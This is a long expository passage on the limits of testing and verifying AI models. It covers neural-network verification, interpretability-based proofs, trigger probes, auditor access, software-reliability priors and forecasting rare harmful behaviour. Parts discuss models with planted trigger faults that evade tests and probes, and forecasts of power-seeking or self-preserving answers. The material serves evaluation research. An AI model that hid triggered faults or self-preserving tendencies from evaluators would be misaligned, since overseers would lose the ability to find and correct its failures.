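Asking a model the same question in several ways can reveal that it is unreliable, for example if its answer to a multiple-choice question changes when the evaluator shuffles the options. But a model that has learned something false about the subject will give the same wrong answer each time. Talwar compares shuffling the options to self-correction, but the resemblance is slight. The adder's self-corrector works because it replaces a sum the model may get wrong with random sums that it almost certainly gets right. Nobody knows how to replace the question of whether a particular contract is enforceable with random legal questions whose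 answers would settle it.

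## What access to the model's internals adds

A network of 40 artificial neurons can add two 20-bit numbers. Each neuron is a *ReLU*, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In each column, let $s$ be the sum of the two digits and the incoming carry. Two neurons give the outgoing carry, and the digit follows from it:

$$\text{carry}=\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2),\qquad \text{digit}=s-2\cdot\text{carry}.$$

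If the incoming carry is 0 or 1, then $s$ is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Anyone who can read the weights can work out all four cases. The carries are 0, 0, 1, 1 and the digits are 0, 1, 0, 1, all correct. The first column has no incoming carry, and each column passes a correct carry to the next, so at most 80 small calculations prove that all 1.1 trillion sums are right.

A black-box evaluator could never conclude this from 80 queries. The matching-transcript argument applies only when two models give the evaluator identical evidence, but an adder with a hidden interval of errors has different weights from a perfect one. The faulty adder contains extra neurons, and any proof has to account for their effect on the output.

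Chip makers began using proofs of this kind seriously after Intel's Pentium division fault. Trained networks are harder to prove things about because their internal parts have no labels saying what they do, so researchers have written programs that search for proofs automatically.

### Verifying a network step by step

In the yearly competition for these programs, the strongest entries combine *linear bound propagation* with *branch and bound*, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The two carry neurons are enough to show how this works.

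The user first states a property, made up of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the output. For example, the property might be that the carry is at most 1 for every real number $s$ between 0 and 3. The verifier then looks for a counterexample, an $s$ in that range with a carry above 1, and must either find one or prove that none exists.

Next, the verifier writes the network as a set of constraints. All are linear except the ReLUs, each of which is linear only once we know whether its neuron is on or off. Here, each of the two neurons can be on or off, depending on $s$.

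The crudest way to bound the output is to bound each neuron separately. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so the carry is at most 2. This is too weak, because it combines the first neuron's value at $s=3$ with the second's value at $s\le2$. Linear bound propagation keeps track of the common input by enclosing each neuron between straight lines in $s$:

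$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)\le\tfrac23 s,\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)\ge\alpha(s-2)\ \text{ for any }\alpha\text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Subtracting gives an upper bound on the carry for each choice of $\alpha$. With the best choice, $\alpha=2/3$, the terms in $s$ cancel and the carry is at most 4/3. That is better than 2 but doesn't prove the claim.

The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If $s\le2$, the second neuron is off and the carry is $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$, which is at most 1. If $s\ge2$, both neurons are on and the carry is $(s-1)-(s-2)=1$. The claim holds in both cases, and the splits and their bounds form a certificate. If the claim had been that the carry never exceeds 0.9, the search would have found the counterexample $s=2$, which anyone can check by running the network.

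The winning program in 2026, α,β-CROWN, does this for whole networks on graphics processors. It adjusts the slopes of the lines by gradient ascent and includes the conditions from each split when computing the bounds.

### How far verification reaches

Once the verifier has fixed the state of every neuron, the network is linear and the bound can be exact, so the method always finishes in principle. But $n$ undecided neurons can require up to $2^n$ branches, and probably no method avoids such growth in every case.

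The reason is that verifying ReLU networks is at least as hard as *3-SAT*. A 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause on a list, such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$". No known algorithm is fast on all such lists. If 1 means true and 0 means false, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_1-x_2)$ outputs 1 when that clause is false and 0 when it is true. A network with one neuron per clause can therefore check a whole list, and two more neurons per variable are enough to reject inputs other than 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

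The competition includes 100 networks built in this way, from lists with up to 100 variables. Four programs settled all of them, so the worst case need not arise at that size. α,β-CROWN produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples within the time limits on the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table gives some of its results.

| Networks | Parameters | What each claim covers | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
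| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Every state of a system with 2 to 6 dimensions | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Part of a space with 5 dimensions | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to one image | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Tiny changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between 1 and 150,528 pixels of one image | 18 of 18 |

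A network's size does not reliably predict how hard its problems are to settle. The program settled every problem for the largest network, VGG-16, but only about three fifths of those for transformers two thousand times smaller. Attention is harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU is, and some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change.

Most of the claims about images concern *local robustness*, meaning the network's answer stays the same when an image changes slightly. Such a proof covers infinitely many untested inputs, but they are all near one tested image. To prove that the network is right on every input, the verifier would also need a formal definition of the right answer. Such definitions exist for addition and for the controllers in the first row, but nobody has written one for recognizing dogs in pictures.

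Verifiers also contain bugs, and the competition can catch only some of them. The organizers can easily check a counterexample, but they mostly have to trust a verdict of "proved" unless another program finds a counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at transformers, but a program that always answered "proved" would have had the same score, because the benchmark's designers had removed the problems for which they could find counterexamples, and no program found any among the rest.

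The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) applies the same idea to AI systems generally, using the term *certifiable machine learning* for systems that produce results together with verifiable certificates that the results can be trusted. Self-proving models produce such certificates for single answers, and a checkable proof from a verifier would certify a claim about a whole region of inputs.

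Even a valid proof may apply to a slightly different model from the one that runs, because many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that whether a counterexample very close to the boundary is valid can depend on the details of how a computer runs the network.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

The proof for the 40-neuron adder was short because we knew what each part was for. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to recover this kind of knowledge from trained weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this knowledge also makes proofs about trained models shorter.

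They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to test them all. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of them.

The models have a single layer, and they attend mostly to the largest number and then copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

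A proof here consists of a calculation on the weights and a mathematical argument that the calculation's result can never exceed the model's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of doing the calculation. The table shows results for five of them, averaged over the 151 models.

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the model: run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
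| The separate paths through the architecture | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The mechanism as well | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |
| The mechanism, with cruder attention bounds | 2 million | 31.6% |

The second proof cuts the work by a factor of about four million. Attention produces a weighted average of what the individual numbers contribute, so an input with several different numbers behaves like a blend of simpler inputs. For example, the model gets (10, 50, 20, 30) right if it is right on every input built from those numbers that contains 50, ends in 30 and uses at most one of 10 and 20. This rule follows from the architecture, whereas a software tester would have to assume one like it.

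The third proof also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. It can therefore group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for them. This reduces the computation further, but the certified accuracy falls because the description of the mechanism is only approximately true.

The refinement missing from the fourth proof shows how better understanding can tighten a bound with about the same amount of computation. To save time, the calculation finds the worst case of two terms separately, even though both depend on the same number. It may therefore combine values that cannot occur together, as the crude bound on the carry did. Inspecting the weights shows that one of the terms hardly varies with its other input. Moving that term's average into the first calculation keeps most of the dependence and raises the certified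 accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

Gross and colleagues also compared the 151 models under proofs of the same length. In each model, one pattern accounts for nearly all of the attention scores and is on average about 620 times stronger than the next. The more dominant this pattern was, the higher the accuracy they could prove. So a description that fits the model well allows a stronger proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method, along with two follow-up papers, for grading explanations of how models work.

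These proofs are an inefficient way to show average accuracy. About 60 fresh tests with no errors are enough to show with 95% confidence that a model's accuracy is at least 95%, and they require no understanding of how the model works. But a proof gives certainty and identifies the inputs it covers. For the average model, the second proof leaves about 787,000 inputs uncovered, of which the model gets about 13,000 wrong. An evaluator could find the model's exact accuracy by testing only those 787,000 inputs, about a twentieth of the total.

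It is doubtful that this would work for large models. The weights also contain small irregularities that no one can explain, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. In a one-layer model, Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately. Each error was small, but the worst-case total was orders of magnitude larger than the actual total, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice, and suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens.

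### Probes of known quality

A less ambitious way to use the internals is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts something about it. Srivastava, whose black-box bounds concern models that fail on trigger inputs, also considers an evaluator with a probe that flags triggers. The probe's quality is

$$\gamma=\text{(share of triggers flagged)}+\text{(share of other inputs not flagged)}-1,$$

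which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses. To estimate the error rate in deployment to within $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\eta$, his theorem asks for

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from deployment and as many from testing. (Here $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy wanted, not the probability of a trigger.) For a probe that is right on 90% of triggers and 90% of other inputs, $\gamma$ is 0.8. An accuracy of one percentage point with 95% confidence then takes about 1.5 million samples of each kind.

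An evaluator who can judge the model's outputs in deployment, as the café owner can by checking receipts, doesn't need the probe. By Hoeffding's inequality, the plain average of about 18,400 judged outputs is just as accurate.

A probe would be more useful if the evaluator could judge outputs only in testing and used the probe to find out how common triggers are in deployment. But then the evaluator would have to learn from the tests how often the model fails on triggers, and no number of samples is enough if the tests contain no triggers. Srivastava's proof wrongly assumes that every test sample is informative about triggers.

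His correction for the probe's mistakes is also wrong. Suppose a probe never raises a false alarm but misses half the triggers, so $\gamma=1/2$. Every flagged input is then a trigger, so the error rate among flagged inputs is already the correct error rate for triggers. The formula doubles it, which gives a model that always fails on triggers an error rate of 200%.

These flaws might be repairable, but the assumption that somebody knows $\gamma$ is a bigger problem. An evaluator can measure the probe's false alarms on ordinary inputs, but measuring the share of triggers it catches requires a collection of triggers, and none exists for a fault that nobody has seen. An evaluator could plant faults in copies of the model and test the probe on those, but the result applies to the unknown fault only if that fault produces similar internal activity. Srivastava himself points out that triggers scattered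 by a hash function need not form a recognizable cluster in the model's internal activity.

Small mistakes about the probe's error rates matter when triggers are rare. Suppose the probe flags 0.1% of deployment inputs and the evaluator believes the probe's false alarm rate is also 0.1%. The evaluator will then estimate that no inputs are triggers. If the probe actually never raises false alarms, every flagged input is a trigger, and sampling more deployment inputs will not correct the estimate.

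An evaluator can still use a probe of unknown quality to search for failures, by querying the model on the inputs the probe flags and judging the answers in the usual way. A single wrong sum found this way would expose the adder's hidden interval.

### How much access auditors need

At the start of 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary models were mostly black-box. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should get much more access. They distinguished *white-box* access, which lets auditors examine a model's weights, internal activity and gradients and train it further, from *outside-the-box* access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

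White-box access helps mostly by making faults easier to find. Gradients show how the output responds to small changes in the input, so an auditor can search in a promising direction instead of guessing. Further training can bring out a dangerous capability that no prompt has elicited, which partly addresses the difficulty of showing that a capability is absent. An auditor can also test the model without the filters around it. An auditor who has the training data can check directly whether it included a benchmark, which outsiders have to infer from the model's scores.

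Developers worry about leaks, so Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any procedure they like on the model without being able to copy its weights, in addition to using secure research sites and legal safeguards. They also recall that Google, when lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways, such as input/output auditing, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is plainly false for an error in one sum out of four million if someone can read the code.

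Even a better search can miss errors, so finding none does not prove that there are none. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard gradient searches. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that relies on such a search, found none. Under cryptographic assumptions, some planted faults cannot be found efficiently even by someone who has the weights. In that case, records of who trained the model, and on what data, may be better evidence than the weights, because they can help show whether anyone had the chance to plant a fault.

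## Whether real models fail in the way the proof supposes

The proof of Theorem 3.10 deliberately breaks the adder, but nobody trains a model this way. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on examples, and it doesn't depend on which inputs an evaluator will try later. A critic can therefore accept that the theorem limits what an evaluator can guarantee about every model in a class, but still doubt that it matters in practice, where the question is what to believe about one trained model.

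### Simplicity on both sides

The critic can add that neural networks are biased towards simple functions. In 2019, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis drew random weights for a small network with seven input bits and one output bit. There are $2^{128}$ such functions, so if all were equally likely, practically none would come up twice. Some came up many times, and these tended to have short descriptions. If training has the same bias, it should find the ordinary rule for addition rather than a more complicated one with an extra clause about 700,000, because the ordinary rule is the simplest that fits a large number of correct sums.

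The hidden interval is simple too. Its failure indicator needs 82 gates, and a preference for small circuits does not rule out a circuit with 82 more gates than necessary.

Suppose that each extra bit in a model's description halves its prior probability. Specifying where the interval starts takes 40 bits, which makes any particular interval about a trillion times less likely. But there are also about a trillion intervals, so the two factors cancel. The odds then depend only on how many bits it takes to specify the interval's length and the wiring that changes the answer. If that takes 20 bits, the perfect adder is about a million times more likely than all the interval faults together.

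So the critic is right that simplicity can heavily favour perfection, but the evaluator's tests add almost nothing to this. A million correct sums raise the odds from about 1.05 million to one to at most 1.4 million to one. The figure of 20 bits is also invented. The real number depends on the language we use to describe models, and nobody knows which language best reflects the kinds of models that training tends to produce.

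A function that can be built from few gates may not be easy for a network to learn. Rahaman and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn the slowly varying parts of a function first. A spike that covers one four-millionth of a line varies very fast, so such networks would tend to learn it late, which supports the critic. However, a language model receives digits as text, so 699,999 and 700,000 may not be close together as inputs.

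Simplicity can also cause errors. "Every fourth year is a leap year" is simpler than the true rule and wrong three times in 400 years. Similarly, a network with limited depth might add binary numbers by computing each carry from a limited number of preceding columns. This works for almost all random pairs, but fails when two 1s in one column produce a carry that must pass through a long run of columns containing exactly one 1 each.

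The table shows how often this would happen in 20-bit addition, and how likely such an adder is to pass a million fresh tests.

| Model fails when a carry must pass through at least | Error rate | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 columns | 1 in 410 | practically none |
| 15 columns | 1 in 26,000 | practically none |
| 17 columns | 1 in 175,000 | 0.3% |
| 18 columns | 1 in 524,000 | 15% |
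| 19 columns | 1 in 2.1 million | 62% |

The adder in the last row is wrong on 524,288 pairs, nearly twice as many as the adder with the hidden interval, and random tests will probably miss them all. But anyone who knows how addition works would try 1 + 1,048,575 and find the fault. The most important difference between plausible faults and those the proof supposes seems to be that plausible faults tend to have causes, and an evaluator who can guess the cause knows which inputs to test.

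### What a clean record does to the odds

Bayes' rule says how much a clean record should change an evaluator's mind:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{perfect}\mid\text{clean})}{\Pr(\text{imperfect}\mid\text{clean})}=\frac{\Pr(\text{perfect})}{\Pr(\text{imperfect})}\times\frac{1}{\Pr(\text{clean}\mid\text{imperfect})}.$$

A perfect adder always produces a clean record, so the strength of that evidence depends on how likely an imperfect adder is to produce one too. That chance depends on which faults the evaluator considers likely. For the proof's intervals it is at least 3/4, so a clean record multiplies the odds that the adder is perfect by at most 4/3. This adds little to the evaluator's prior confidence, which rises at most from 50% to the 57% calculated earlier, from 1% to 1.3%, or from 99% to 99.25%.

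Other beliefs about faults give very different results for the same million fresh tests.

| If the adder is imperfect, then | Odds of perfection multiply by | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| its failures are a random interval of 274,877 inputs | at most 4/3 | at most 57% |
| its error rate is equally likely to have any order of magnitude, down to one input in $2^{40}$ | 2.1 | 68% |
| its error rate is at least 1 in 100,000 | at least 22,000 | at least 99.995% |
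| its error rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% | 1 million | 99.9999% |

Someone who holds the belief in the last row will find the million tests overwhelming evidence. That belief nearly rules out hidden errors in advance, even though it seems neutral, because it gives error rates below one in a million a total probability of only one in a million. The second row spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so about half of it falls on error rates too low for a million tests to reliably detect.

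Software engineers call the chance that a faulty program fails a test its *testability*. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, show that claims about testability are easier to understand as assumptions about how failure rates are distributed. Knowing only the average testability isn't enough. Suppose half of all imperfect adders fail on every input and the other half fail on a single pair. Even a million clean tests only double the odds that an adder is perfect, because they rule out the first half and leave the second almost untouched. Yet the average testability is about one half, and if every imperfect adder had that testability, twenty clean tests would be almost conclusive.

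### The probability of perfection

Engineers who certify aircraft and reactors have worked on this problem for decades. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how anyone could know that software meets such a requirement before it has flown.

They describe the assessor's prior belief about the failure rate by a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

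$$\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a.$$

The same calculation works with queries in place of hours. When $a=1$, the assessor starts out giving the program an even chance of answering $b$ queries without error, and after $t_0$ correct answers gives it an even chance of answering another $b+t_0$ without error. A million correct sums therefore add a million to this number. To give the program an even chance of a billion more correct sums after that test, the assessor must have started out giving it an even chance of 999 million.

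Littlewood and Strigini also consider an assessor who starts with a special kind of complete ignorance, for whom the formula reduces to $t_0/(t_0+t)$. After seeing a million correct sums, this assessor assigns a 50% chance that the next million will all be correct, but only about a 0.1% chance that the next billion will be.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculate how long such testing would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single copy on test would take 1.14 million years on average to fail once. Testing 10,000 copies would reduce that to 114 years. Systems that receive few inputs in use and can be tested quickly need less time. Butler and Finelli estimate about 16 months for a system that handles one input a day and takes a tenth of a second per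 test.

The gamma curve assigns no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. Every program it describes will eventually fail, so the chance of surviving shrinks towards zero as use goes on. If the assessor instead thinks there is a 50% chance that the adder is perfect, a clean record can't lower that figure, so the chance of a billion correct sums is at least 50% rather than 0.1%. Over long periods of use, confidence that a program is perfect can therefore matter much more than its estimated failure rate.

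Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, describe two extreme positions that grew out of this. The statistical position is that any claim about reliability must rest on inference from realistic testing or use, while the perfectionist position is that there must be convincing signs that the software has no faults. The evidence each side asks for doesn't directly support the other's claim. Both a low failure rate and a good chance of perfection increase the probability of failure-free operation, so the two sides can use that probability as a common measure.

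A given program either has faults or doesn't. To assign a probability to its perfection, Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, suggest treating it as a random draw from all the programs that the same problem and development process could have produced. The probability of imperfection is then the share of those programs that would ever fail in a way that matters. For a trained model, this would be the share of training runs, with different random starting weights and data orderings, that produce a model with at least one error.

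Their main result shows how such a probability can be used. The UK's Sizewell B nuclear plant has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The other is much simpler and doesn't depend on software.

If both were ordinary programs that each fail once in a thousand demands, nobody could claim that they fail together only once in a million. Some demands are harder than others, so a failure of one program makes a failure of the other more likely. But suppose the simple system has a probability $p_B$ of being imperfect, and the complex one fails on a random demand with probability $p_A$. Both can fail only if the complex system fails *and* the simple one is imperfect. Whether the simple system is imperfect doesn't depend on which demand arrives, so for known values of $p_A$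 and $p_B$ the two probabilities can be multiplied:

$$\Pr(\text{both fail})\ \le\ p_A\,p_B.$$

Suppose the café's till prints a sum only when the language model and a small addition circuit agree. If the model is wrong on three sums in a million and there is a 1% chance that the circuit is imperfect, the till prints a wrong sum at most about once in 33 million. The model itself may have millions of errors. (In practice the assessor doesn't know either probability exactly, and doubts about the two may be connected, for example if both designs rely on the same mistaken specification. Littlewood and Rushby treat this separately.)

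### What could justify a strong prior

A good record with earlier products is the most natural source of confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate what it is worth. If a method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and the assessor began with no opinion about its success rate, the probability that it succeeds next time is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

If someone trained ten adders by the same recipe and tested each on all $2^{40}$ pairs without finding an error, an eleventh would be perfect with probability 11/12, or 92%. If its only possible faults were the intervals in the proof, a million tests without an error would raise this to at most 94%. Reaching 99% without testing the next adder would require 98 perfect ones before it.

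Somebody could do this for 20-bit addition. For most tasks, nobody can check even one model completely, so nobody knows how many past products were successes. Littlewood and Strigini add that there is no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so nobody can tell how much the record of one should count for the other. The same difficulty arises when a developer changes a model's training data or size.

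Safety standards prescribe careful development methods, and assessors often treat compliance as evidence of a low failure rate. Povyakalo and Strigini object that there is no scientific basis for claiming that a given set of precautions brings the rate below a particular threshold. The precautions may well make faults less likely, but that fits better with a probability of perfection than with a bound on the failure rate.

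Checking whether standards work is hard for a related reason. Rushby (2014) points out that safety-critical software has to be so good that nobody expects to see it fail, so we can't tell a good standard from a mediocre one by counting failures. He proposes experiments to test a theory that uses confidence that software has no faults to predict, cautiously, how long it will run without failing.

Proof is the strongest source of a prior, but it leaves some doubt. Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof may contain a mistake, and that it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings rather than to the physical system. In 1993 they thought proof might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that it did not yet do so for any. The 40-neuron network, whose 80 cases anyone can check by hand, would be a reasonable candidate today.

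Engineers in other fields can also build in a safety margin. A bridge that has carried 40 tonnes will carry 30, because the load affects the structure gradually. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this reasoning doesn't carry over to software, since a small change in input can completely change the output. The outputs of trained networks may change more gradually when the inputs are real numbers, but text has no obvious equivalent of a heavier load. For an adder, the closest equivalent is perhaps longer numbers, and correct answers on long sums are some evidence that it will also get short ones right.

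### The Pentium division fault

The best-known arithmetic fault in recent decades looked a lot like the one in the proof. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely was summing reciprocals of prime numbers when he noticed that his Pentium computer was dividing incorrectly. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give 1.33382, but the chip returned 1.33374.

The Pentium computed quotients one digit at a time, looking up each digit, from −2 to 2, in a table indexed by the leading bits of the divisor and of the current remainder. Five cells that should have contained 2 contained 0. Most divisions never reached those cells. Tim Coe and Ping Tak Peter Tang showed in 1995 that a division could go wrong only if the divisor began with one of five short bit patterns followed by at least six 1s, which is true of about one divisor in 200.

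In the same year, Vaughan Pratt calculated that about one in nine billion random divisions in the chip's standard double precision was wrong. A million random tests would have had about a 0.01% chance of finding an error. In the shorter single-precision format, only 1,738 combinations of dividend and divisor failed (ignoring powers of two), or one in 40 billion.

The fault therefore had a very short description and a tiny error rate, and its failures lay in a few narrow bands. Nobody put it there to defeat the testers, so ordinary mistakes can produce failure sets like those in the proof.

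But random testing could also have found the fault. The chip took about 75 minutes to do nine billion divisions, so by the rule of three, under four hours of random divisions would have found an error with 95% probability. Multiplying each quotient by its divisor would have exposed most of the wrong ones without a table of correct answers. Once the chip existed, testers could run as many divisions as they had time for. Before that, its designers had to rely on far slower simulations.

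Users did not divide random numbers, either. Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would see an error once in 27,000 years. IBM estimated once every 24 days, assuming many more divisions a day, on numbers more likely to trigger the fault. Intel eventually offered to replace the chips and took a $475 million charge.

A lookup table in hardware can have one wrong cell with correct cells all around it. It is less clear whether training produces such isolated errors.

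### Where other errors have been found

Data from ordinary software suggest that some faults cause errors far more often than others. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent errors first, so each repair reduces the failure rate less than the one before. In another system they examined, the test time needed to reach a given average time between failures grew from 22 times that average after 40 failures to 70 times after 130.

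Butler and Finelli give figures from an earlier experiment in which researchers repaired a program one bug at a time. Its failure probability per input started at 98% and fell to 11% after the first repair, 0.26% after the second, and 0.08% after three more. They fitted a line on which each repair cuts the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. If faults followed that line, their failure rates would be spread evenly over orders of magnitude, as in the second row of the table of beliefs above, where a million clean tests only double the odds of perfection. The evidence for extending the line is thin, though, because most of the fall comes from the first two repairs, and the last three reduced the rate by only about a third each.

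Language models tend to make more arithmetic errors on longer numbers. In 2023 Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4, answering directly, got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, but 4% of products of two four-digit numbers. Current models are far better at arithmetic, and many can run a calculator program instead. Errors like GPT-4's, which become common as soon as the numbers get longer, are easy to find, so they don't fit the proof, which assumes errors that stay rare.

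Studies of how models add suggest what smaller faults might look like. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues found that the language models they examined solved short arithmetic problems with a large collection of rough rules. Many of these rules were single neurons that responded when a number lay in a certain range or the answer followed a certain pattern. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two paths, one that estimated the size of the answer and one that worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9.

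If the part that handles a final 6 and 9 were faulty, about one random sum in 50 would be wrong, and a few hundred tests would almost certainly reveal it. A faulty rule about a range of numbers is closer to the proof's interval, because the model would fail on a block of neighbouring inputs, but that block would have to be extremely narrow to go undetected in a million tests. A rule that affected so few inputs would also have little effect on training loss, so training would do little to create or repair it.

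Trained models that researchers have tested exhaustively also had errors at rates that random testing can easily detect. For example, the small transformers that Gross and colleagues trained were wrong on 0.08% of inputs on average. At that error rate, 4,000 fresh tests would find an error about 96% of the time. However, these models were not first selected for passing a million tests. Models that had passed would have rarer errors, because the tests would have screened out those with frequent errors.

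Failures do seem to cluster, even in models with high test scores. In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck and colleagues (2021) tested a transformer that found integrals of mathematical expressions. It did very well on random problems from its training distribution. They then searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which produces new problems by making small changes to the ones the model gets wrong. Differentiating the model's answer shows whether it is right, so the search needed no human judge. The search found large collections of failures, including on simple problems.

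The reliability tests by Kim and colleagues also suggest that failures cluster. Sampling near known failures could not have reduced the number of model runs so much if the failures had been scattered evenly.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

Testing a language model that samples its answers can show more than whether the model passed. The model may refuse a dangerous request a thousand times and still have a small probability of complying, and that probability is larger for some requests than for others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test.

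For each query $x$, Jones and colleagues measure the *elicitation probability* $p(x)$, the probability that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the value that $p(x)$ reaches or exceeds for a share $1/n$ of queries. The highest elicitation probability among $n$ deployment queries should be roughly $Q(n)$. An evaluator with only $m$ test queries can't observe $Q(n)$ directly when $n$ is much larger than $m$, so they extrapolate it from the test queries.

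They first convert each probability into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which increases with $p$. They assume that, among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln Q(n)$ by the same factor.

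Suppose the top 1% of test queries each have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. In powers of ten, the exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from six to four. Shrinking it by another third gives a probability of about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000, and a further third gives about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. The evaluator would have forecast a substantial risk from a test in which probably no sampled answer was harmful.

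The expectation of a straight line is based on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution, and a straight line corresponds to the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues motivate this choice by analogy with how regularly language models' losses fall during training. The analogy is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that the scores follow the Gumbel type or that a test of a thousand queries has reached the part of the tail where the line is accurate.

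They checked the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer.

The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so most forecasts were useful but some were very bad. The method underestimated the risk, which gives false reassurance, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

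In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key piece of information. Their forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether some query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they varied the instructions given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and forecast how often it would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in the worst probability was five percentage points, although such answers may not reflect what a model would do in a real situation.

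These deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, while popular models receive billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues think the line should extend further, but nobody has checked it at that scale. They also draw the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that real attackers adapt their queries to the model.

The method would work best for faults that develop gradually. If an adder that samples its answers becomes slightly less certain with each extra column a carry passes through, its probabilities on ordinary sums are evidence that it may fail on the longest carries. The method's assumption about the tail then links the tested inputs to the untested ones, as a structural assumption would.

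It would miss a fault that ordinary queries never come close to setting off. If one query in four million contains a trigger that always makes the model misbehave, the ten highest scores among a thousand ordinary queries give no evidence of it. The deterministic adder with the hidden interval is the extreme case. On each of the million sums it got right, its probability of a wrong answer was exactly zero, so there are no near misses to extrapolate from.
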